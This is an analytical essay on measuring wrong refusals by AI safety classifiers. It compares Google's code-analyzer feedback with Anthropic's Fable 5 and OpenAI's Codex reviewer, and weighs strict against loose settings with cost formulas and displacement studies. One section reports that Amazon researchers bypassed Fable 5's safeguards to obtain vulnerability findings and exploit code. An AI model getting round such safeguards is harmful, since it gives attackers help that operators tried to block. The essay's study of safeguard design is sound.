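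Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day. Google switches off an analyzer if its "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks. (The engineers' article states the ratio the other way round, which would switch off the best analyzers.) For example, Google would switch off an analyzer with 200 requests for a fix and 30 complaints, a ratio of 15%, until its author improved it. Google has rarely had to remove an analyzer permanently, but it has several times switched one off while the author revised a few noisy checks.

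The owners also learn from the content of complaints. Developers complained weekly about the check on text formatting, even though it was right every time. They stopped once its message explained that the function accepts only `%s`. A team that only counted complaints might have weakened the check instead.

Google can also limit an analyzer to the projects that want it. One analyzer warns when a change would stop a program from reading data that an older version saved. Teams that store such data rely on the warning, but other teams find it annoying. By January 2018 Google had about 70 optional analyses, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one.

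Surveys reach developers who never click either button. When Google's engineers asked developers who had received a proposed fix to existing code, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

These methods do little to reveal missed bugs, because developers can only respond to warnings they see. An analyzer that reported one obvious fault a year and missed everything else would have a perfect record by these measures. Google can accept this because tests and human reviewers also check the code.

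### Fable 5 from June to September

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin | Some fell back to a weaker model; fallbacks of all kinds occurred in under 5% of sessions |
| June 12 | The US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model | Nobody could use Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier | More wrong flags in routine coding |
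| August 7 | Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards |

At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

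Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its tests were right, the model went offline for 19 days after its safeguards missed something attackers could already do with other models.

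The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no figure for the resulting increase in wrong flags.

Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the government approved it for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government seems to have cared at least as much about knowing who the users were as about how strict the classifier was.

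Anthropic had deliberately started with a very broad block in biology because, it says, perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. To narrow the block, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Users could then ask Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

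It isn't clear how much complaints contributed to these improvements. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. But the company had already announced at launch that it would narrow the safeguards, so complaints may have affected the timing more than the decision.

Anthropic took 18 days from the order to announce a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. It took 59 days from launch to narrow the biology block, and nearly three months to reduce the interruptions in cybersecurity. Blocking one known technique is a smaller task than letting through thousands of harmless questions without also letting through dangerous ones, so the longer times don't prove that Anthropic cared less about wrong refusals.

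### A better classifier or a moved boundary

A check can intervene less often because it has become more accurate, the company permits more, or the company accepts more misses. Suppose a check blocks 1,000 requests a week. Of these, 450 are harmless, 450 ask for help finding software flaws, which the company doesn't yet allow, and 100 ask for code to exploit flaws. Each of the following changes cuts the number of blocked requests by 40%.

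| | Harmless requests blocked | Flaw-finding requests blocked | Exploit requests blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 450 | 450 | 100 | 1,000 |
| More accurate classifier | 50 | 450 | 100 | 600 |
| Company permits flaw-finding | 450 | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| Company raises the threshold | 230 | 300 | 70 | 600 |

The more accurate classifier helps honest users without letting any more exploit requests through. Permitting flaw-finding helps security teams, but the check wrongly refuses ordinary programming questions as often as before. Raising the threshold helps both groups, but the check misses 30 exploit requests that it used to catch. Readers can't tell from the total which of these changes the company made.

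Counting only false positives can be even more confusing. If a false positive is a block the company didn't intend, the check has 450 before the change. After the company permits flaw-finding, the 50 remaining blocks on such requests also count as false positives. The total rises to 500, even though the check blocks 400 fewer requests.

Fable 5.1 combined at least two of these changes, since Anthropic made the classifiers more precise and began to allow searches for software flaws. The September version still routes requests for penetration tests, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to weaker models. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 60% came from better accuracy and how much from the new permission.

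The 60% reduction also depends on the starting point. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which apparently means the stricter ones from July. If false positives rose from 100 a day at launch to 150 in July, a 60% cut would leave 60. That is 40% fewer than at launch, because part of the cut reversed the July increase. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

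Anthropic has also described the 85% cut in biology in two ways. In August it described a cut in all biology-related fallbacks, and in September a cut in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on professional research. By the August description, 150 would remain, so Fable must have started answering some of the professional questions. By the September description, 320 could remain, a total cut of 68%, because fallbacks on professional research might not have fallen at all.

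A company could avoid this confusion by having experts label a set of requests once, running the old and new classifiers on that set, and reporting the results for each kind of request. Because the labels would stay fixed, the comparison would show whether the classifier improved. The company could then state separately what it has newly decided to permit.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

In July 2026, OpenAI reversed a change to one of its checks within days. Its programming tool Codex can submit risky actions for review by an AI agent, which decides whether to allow them. OpenAI designed this reviewer to block actions such as sending passwords to untrusted destinations or permanently destroying data.

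According to OpenAI's July 13 release note, quoted in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post about the tool, OpenAI restored the reviewer's previous policy after "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning a change to its written instructions that had made it worse. The post dates that change to July 9 and identifies it as the cause of false alarms about routine code uploads. The quoted note doesn't mention false alarms, so the rollback is better established than the reason for it.

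OpenAI could act quickly because it had an earlier version to restore. Complaints about the reviewer are also decent evidence of mistakes, as they are at Google. When the reviewer correctly stops Codex from deleting a folder or leaking a password, it usually protects the person using Codex, who then has little reason to complain.

OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy and lets companies and individual users change it. It could hardly do the same with a classifier meant to stop users from attacking other people.

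In October OpenAI made a change closer to Google's rewording of the `%s` warning. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer explanations of safety blocks, along with safer follow-up prompts that the user can select. Google could tell developers exactly what had triggered its warning, but an equally exact explanation of a cybersecurity block would show an attacker what to change.

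### Why complaints are a poorer guide to refusals

Operators who applied Google's 10% rule to AI assistants would switch off every safety check, however accurate, because a user who is correctly refused has no reason to click anything like "Please fix".

Attackers can also complain. Suppose an assistant refuses 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones in a week. If 3% of the honest users complain and 30% of the attackers do, the company gets 27 complaints from honest users and 30 from attackers. More than half of the complaints come from attackers, even though 90% of the refusals were wrong.

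Complaints about an AI assistant's refusals are harder to judge than complaints about Google's code analyzers. The owner of an analyzer can look at the code and see whether the warning was right. But Anthropic warns that skilled attackers disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research, and an attacker who is refused can repeat the same cover story in a complaint.

Missed harms are also harder to see than missed bugs. If an analyzer overlooks a bug that crashes a program, the program's owner will probably notice the crash. If an assistant helps someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not know that an assistant was involved, and the attacker won't report it. A company that loosens its check too far may therefore see complaints fall without seeing the harm it has allowed.

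A miss that becomes public can lead to a suspension that diverts far more requests than the safeguards normally do. Users still had Claude Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so the suspension worked like a fallback on every request. If Fable's safeguards normally divert 0.1% of requests, which is roughly the launch rate at 50 requests per session, they would take about 52 years to divert as many requests as the suspension did.

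This gives a company a strong reason to be strict, even if it cares only about keeping its model available. Suppose a tighter classifier diverts 0.15% of requests instead of 0.1%. Over a year, the extra fallbacks equal about 0.18 days of suspension. The tighter classifier would make up for this loss if it lowered the yearly chance of another 19-day suspension by one percentage point. The harm it prevents would be a further benefit.

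Anthropic has built more formal procedures for misses than for wrong refusals. It opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5's safeguards. It also announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic has drafted a scale for grading bypasses from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. Staff may raise a calculated grade but never lower it. A bypass scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, as Amazon's bypass probably would have, by Anthropic's account of it. In the same announcements, Anthropic only invites feedback on wrong refusals and promises further improvements.

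### What an operator could measure

A random sample of refusals, judged by experts, would include those that nobody complained about. But the sample of 400 suggested earlier would contain only 20 refusals about biology if biology made up 5% of the total, so a company should sample each subject separately. With 100 refusals per subject, the company could estimate the share that were wrong to within about six percentage points when the true share is near 10%. Mixing in requests the assistant answered, without telling the experts which are which, would keep them from assuming every request is suspicious.

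Getting permission to read the conversations has become harder. At launch, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Customers objected, and since September eligible ones have been able to use Fable without this retention. A new system will store the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, and by default the customer will do any human review.

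Anthropic will therefore depend more on its customers to find wrong refusals. Anthropic can't tell from a request whether a consultant had permission to test a hospital's network, but the hospital's security chief can easily confirm it. The security chief also wants fewer interruptions, though, and may be too quick to call a refusal wrong. Anthropic could have outside experts check some of the customer's judgments.

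Appeals would take less work, since users would pick out the cases. They are better for finding mistakes than for counting them. Suppose users appeal 200 of 10,000 refusals and experts agree with 120 of the appeals. That 60% rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. But if 80 of the 120 successful appeals concern the same kind of request, the company knows what to fix first.

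A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that Fable 5 often fell back on terms central to defensive work, such as CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws. The practitioner also mistook Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions for a false-positive rate, so the complaint helps locate a likely fault but not estimate how common it is.

A company could also grade wrong refusals by severity, as Anthropic does with bypasses. A simple count gives the same weight to a blocked exam question about giraffes, which delays a student by a minute, and a blocked request during a network break-in, which could leave the attacker inside for longer. The grade could depend on how much help the user lost, how quickly they could get it elsewhere and how many others had the same problem.

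These measures don't count misses, which a random sample is unlikely to find. In the earlier example of a million requests, the check missed 50 harmful ones among the roughly 989,000 it let through, so experts would have to read nearly 20,000 answers to find one. Operators would find more misses by having experts read requests that scored just below the threshold and by hiring people to attack the check. Even these methods can miss problems. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but by three days after the launch the government knew of Amazon's narrower bypass.

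## Whether fewer wrong refusals make AI use safer overall

A stricter check stops more harmful requests, but it isn't always safer overall, because it also refuses more honest users, some of whom need the answer to protect other people.

### Two settings for the same check

Suppose an assistant receives the same million requests as in the earlier example, 1,000 of them harmful. Its operator can choose a strict setting, A, or a looser one, B. The numbers are invented.

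| | Setting A | Setting B | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 90% | |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 100 | 50 more |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Wrong refusals | 9,990 | 999 | 8,991 fewer |

Let H be the average harm from answering one harmful request, s the share of that harm the person could cause anyway with another model, and c the average cost of one wrong refusal. Setting B adds 50 × H(1 − s) of harm and saves 8,991 × c, so it is better when

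H(1 − s) / c < 8,991 / 50, or about 180.

If a wrong refusal costs $10 and attackers have no other model, B is better as long as a harmful answer does less than about $1,800 of damage. If attackers could do 80% of the damage anyway, the limit rises to about $9,000.

The cost c includes the user's wasted time, defensive work that doesn't get done (such as patching a security hole), and any protections the user loses by moving to a model with fewer safeguards. A fallback to a weaker model lowers c, which makes the strict setting easier to justify. If it cuts c from $10 to $1, the $9,000 limit falls to $900.

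The answer usually depends most on H because H varies most, from almost nothing for a rude joke to a huge number of deaths for a biological weapon. The share s matters most when it is close to 1. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the limit on H, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by ten.

Buyers of code analyzers face a similar choice. *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments*, a paper from the analyzer maker GrammaTech, compares three hypothetical tools on a program with 100 undiscovered faults. A balanced tool finds 60 faults and raises 60 false alarms. A tool tuned to raise few false alarms finds 30 faults and raises seven or eight, and a thorough one finds 95 but raises 855. The balanced tool saves the most money, while the thorough one costs slightly more than it saves.

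The thorough tool does badly because GrammaTech assumes that people overlook real faults when most warnings are false. If people recognized every real fault, the thorough tool would be the best by about $100,000 at GrammaTech's prices. An assistant's check acts automatically, so its wrong refusals don't cause it to overlook harmful requests. The case for a balanced analyzer therefore doesn't directly apply to refusals.

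### How much harm a refusal prevents

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage a model gives a determined user beyond what documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide, and notes that few experiments have measured it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tentatively estimates that AI raised the total risk in seven of nine attack scenarios. That estimate compares attackers who use AI with attackers who don't, but to estimate s, an operator needs to know how much its own model adds to what an attacker could do with other models.

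*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much misuse safeguards prevent. Testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and experts estimate how much time attackers would be willing to spend.

| | Time the attack takes | Amateurs who would persist |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 2 |
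| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 20 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 9 months | 4 |

In this invented case, the assistant adds two persistent attackers even with its safeguards, and would add 18 without them. The safeguards make the attack take so long that most people give up, though it is still possible.

This way of counting makes setting B look worse than the 50 extra misses suggest. If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs an average of 20 attempts to get one answer under A, which catches 95% of harmful requests, and ten under B, which catches 90%. Getting 20 answers would take about 400 requests under A and 200 under B. If the company bans people for repeated suspicious requests, the attacker is also more likely to lose the account under A.

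The share s also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw just before then would have been very useful to attackers, but the same ability is no use to them now because every scanner detects it. Open-weight models are several months behind in cybersecurity, so a refusal today may only delay an attacker until one catches up. That delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix the flaw.

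One objection to subtracting harm that other models make possible is that the total risk could grow exponentially if every company compares its model with existing ones, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the harm attackers could do with the best earlier one. Every company can call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the total is 2.6 times as high.

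The objection is weaker for open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw them from attackers, so an operator can reasonably count the harm they make possible as part of s. A rival's hosted assistant is different because the rival could tighten its safeguards next month. If two companies each loosen their checks because the other's assistant would answer anyway, each company's decision helps make the other's excuse true.

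Companies could estimate s better if they knew how well safeguards work in practice, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence from real-world use as limited.

### Everyday questions, cybersecurity and biological weapons

The next table applies the formula to three kinds of request. The inputs are again invented, and the limit is still 180.

| | Everyday questions | Cybersecurity | Biological weapons |
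|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one harmful answer (H) | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share possible anyway (s) | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a wrong refusal (c) | $1 | $20 | $50 |
| H(1 − s) / c | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Better setting | B | A | A |

B is fairly clearly better for everyday questions, such as the one about poisonous garden plants, and would still be better if H were ten times higher.

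In cybersecurity, if attackers could do 95% of the harm anyway, the ratio falls from 500 to 125 and B becomes better. B is also better if a wrong refusal costs $100, as it easily could during a break-in. But if the model can find a flaw that no other model can, s is close to zero and the ratio is about 2,500. This supports Anthropic's decision to distinguish between flaws that other widely available models can find and those they can't.

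For biological weapons, H is an average over very unlikely disasters. The $1,000,000 could represent a one-in-a-million chance that the answer contributes to an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. Even if attackers could do 99% of the harm without the answer, the ratio would be 200 and A would still be slightly better.

The limit of 180 assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful, which won't be true in every field. If all the harmful requests are among the 20,000 about cybersecurity, and the check applies only to cybersecurity requests, B spares just 171 honest users while still missing 50 more attackers. The limit drops to about 3.4, and A is much better. If only one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, the limit rises to about 18,000 and B becomes better.

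In that last case, raising the chance of disaster from one in a million to two in a million would make A better again. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so we can't use the formula to decide whether A is better for biology. But it does show what people must disagree about if they reach different conclusions about biology.

### The argument from catastrophic misuse

Anthropic defends launching Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked on the ground that misuse could be catastrophic. It also argues that s is low, since its tests indicate that the model could give an attacker abilities "they could not find anywhere else". Sending a student's homework question to a weaker model does little harm compared with an epidemic, which cannot be undone.

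The company points to the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies conclude that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. This is stronger evidence for the existence of dangerous users than for the claim that refusals would stop them, because a state with its own laboratories and experts has other ways to get help. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model only delays people who have no other route to a similar one. A refusal would probably hinder a lone amateur more than it would hinder a weapons program.

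The possibility of a disaster can't justify every block. Almost any biology question has a tiny chance of helping an attacker, so a company that accepted no risk would have to keep the model offline. Anthropic accepted some risk by releasing Fable 5, and it narrowed the block two months later.

Wrong refusals can also block rare but enormous benefits. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A check that blocks research on toxins could delay a similar drug. Suppose each wrongly refused biology request had a one-in-a-billion chance of depriving the world of a treatment worth $1 trillion. That would add $1,000 to c and cut the ratio for biology from 10,000 to about 480, so A would still be better. If the chance were one in 100 million, the ratio would be about 50 and B would be better.

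A wrong refusal is more likely to delay a treatment than to prevent it, because researchers can ask colleagues or use a weaker model. Attackers can use weaker models too, but honest researchers can prove who they are. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards. If verification works, it lowers c without changing the check for everyone else, so a strict setting does less damage. It doesn't help researchers who can't qualify.

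A more accurate classifier also makes the choice easier. If Anthropic could catch 95% of harmful requests while wrongly refusing only 0.1% of harmless ones, nobody would need to choose between A and B. The company does not say how many dangerous requests its biology classifier caught before and after it was narrowed, so that improvement may have reduced safety somewhat.

### The defenders' reply

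Security teams argue that strict safeguards hold back defenders while attackers use other models. When commercial models refused to analyze an attack on Hugging Face's systems, the company complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Bianco argues that attackers don't need to trick a strict model, because they can choose one that doesn't refuse. They can also strip the safety training out of an open-weight model. Bianco adds that state-backed hackers banned by AI companies moved to models on their own machines.

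In the formula, the defenders argue that s is close to 1 and c is high. The Hugging Face case is good evidence about c, because the refusals blocked urgent defensive work, but it is weaker evidence about s. The attack came from OpenAI's own models during a test, and Bianco notes that OpenAI had deliberately removed their safeguards, so the case doesn't show a criminal getting around refusals by switching to another model.

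The fact that state-backed hackers switch to an alternative also doesn't show that it works as well as the blocked model. If the alternative finds 60 usable flaws in a month and the blocked model would have found 100, the block prevented 40% of the harm and s is 0.6.

The case for fewer refusals is stronger when the information helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic agrees that finding and responsibly disclosing software flaws is generally good for security, because defenders learn what to fix. A company can often send a software fix to millions of computers within days, but there is no equally fast way to protect people from a new virus. The case is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons.

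The reply also applies less to casual attackers. Commey's model of open-weight releases separates skilled attackers, who can remove an AI model's built-in safeguards, from opportunists, who mostly don't. Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. Under these assumptions, releasing the AI model with safeguards does more good than releasing it with hardly any, even though skilled attackers can remove them.

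Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Releasing the model with minimal restrictions was the best of four policies in 6.8% of them, and releasing it with safeguards was best in 43.6%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of inputs, the share for safeguarded release fell to 33.4%, and keeping the model under the company's control did almost as well.

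### Who leaves because of wrong refusals

Reducing wrong refusals mainly keeps harmless users from switching to models without safeguards. Malicious users still have a reason to switch, because the assistant is supposed to refuse their requests. This weakens the argument some people make that wrong refusals make the world more dangerous by driving users to those models.

Suppose one refusal in ten makes someone leave, and each refusal affects a different person.

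| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users who leave | 95 | 90 |
| Honest users who leave | 999 | 100 |

Setting B keeps 899 more honest users but only five more malicious ones, and those five stay because the check failed to stop them. Losing the honest users is bad for the company, but it reduces overall safety only if those users cause or suffer more harm elsewhere.

### What happened after other bans

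Research on crime, drugs and online communities shows what can happen when people lose access to something harmful. The most useful studies measure total harm as well as where people went instead.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against booters, websites that sell attacks to knock other people's computers or websites offline. In December 2022, police seized the addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, then recovered after about six weeks. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them returned, and the number of attacks showed no clear change.

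These figures give a rough estimate of s. If the seized services had carried out 80 of every 100 attacks and the total fell by 30, then 50 of the 80 happened anyway, and s was about 0.63. Six weeks later, s was close to 1. Some of the data also show a dip the previous Christmas, so the season may explain part of the fall, although Vu and colleagues adjusted for seasonal effects.

An earlier seizure of 15 booter addresses had less encouraging results. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that it did nothing for victims, and that one service had a popular new site within three days. Vu and colleagues cite research that found fewer attacks for a few weeks after the same seizure. Even a temporary disruption may be worthwhile if it discourages casual customers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals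 instead of easy tools for teenagers.

Crime prevention in the physical world has a better record. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that make particular crimes harder to commit. It found that crime moved elsewhere in 26% of 574 observations, while the benefits spread beyond the project in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an estimate of the overall effect, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

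The main warning comes from the painkiller OxyContin, which its maker changed in August 2010 to make it harder to abuse. Heroin deaths began to rise the next month, and Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) estimate that a heroin death replaced every opioid death the change prevented, which makes s equal to 1 in the formula. *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* reports that, over a longer period, deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin, and the growth of illegal markets increased overdoses overall. That would put s above 1, which means that blocking the original product did more harm than good.

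Studies of online bans usually give more evidence about where people went than about total harm. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after the forum site Reddit restricted or banned them. Both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts on their new sites, but members of one, r/The_Donald, became more toxic. If a community writes half as many posts and the abusive share rises from 20% to 30%, the number of abusive posts still falls by a quarter. But a smaller, angrier group might do more harm in ways that a count of posts would miss, such as organizing harassment.

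Most members of a banned forum may not leave the wider site. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, studied Reddit's ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020. The most active users of those forums wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit afterwards, and affected users' comments outside the banned forums contained about 20% fewer slurs. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) finds that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit after the same ban. These findings are compatible, since some users can leave while others write more.

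The people who leave can still cause trouble for others. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examines Voat, a site with looser rules that many users joined after Reddit's bans. Toxicity doubled in six of Voat's ordinary communities, on subjects such as games and funny pictures. But Reddit's versions of those communities had about 158 times as much activity, so a large increase on Voat could add less abuse than a small decrease on Reddit removed.

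| What people lost | What they did | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Booter websites | Many services returned with far fewer visitors | 20–40% fewer attacks for about six weeks |
| Easy opportunities for crime | Crime moved in 26% of observations | Usually lower where researchers could estimate it |
| The old form of OxyContin | Many users switched to heroin | No fall in deaths at first, then an increase |
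| Two Reddit communities | Some members moved to new websites | Unknown, with fewer posts but more toxicity in one community |

These cases suggest that blocking a harmful activity can reduce it even when alternatives exist, but the effect may not last. Reformulating OxyContin went badly because many users were dependent on opioids and the replacement was deadlier. Attackers refused by an AI assistant can also be highly motivated, but the open-weight models they could switch to are currently usually less capable than the strongest hosted models. None of the studies examined the effects of mistakenly blocking people who were doing nothing wrong.

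### When an honest user's departure raises harm

When an honest user who does protective work switches to a model that is worse at it, other people can become less safe. A security engineer who switches to a weaker model may miss a vulnerability that the stronger one would have found. This is a problem only if the stronger model would have helped. If it refuses all such work, the engineer is safer with the weaker model that answers.

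A user who leaves may also lose protection. Someone in distress who leaves because of a needless refusal about alcohol may move to a model that won't direct them to help in a crisis. Part of c is therefore the chance that a wrong refusal makes someone leave, multiplied by the harm that follows. If one wrong refusal in ten makes a user leave and each departure does $5 of expected harm, this adds only 50 cents to c. For a user at risk of suicide, the expected harm could add far more to c than all the time that wrong refusals waste.

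A few of the honest users who leave may later ask for something dangerous. Under setting A, 899 more honest users leave than under setting B. If one in 1,000 of them later sends a harmful request that the assistant they left would probably have refused, that is about one harmful request, compared with the 50 extra ones that setting B answers. About one in 18 would have to do so to cancel out the benefit of the stricter check.
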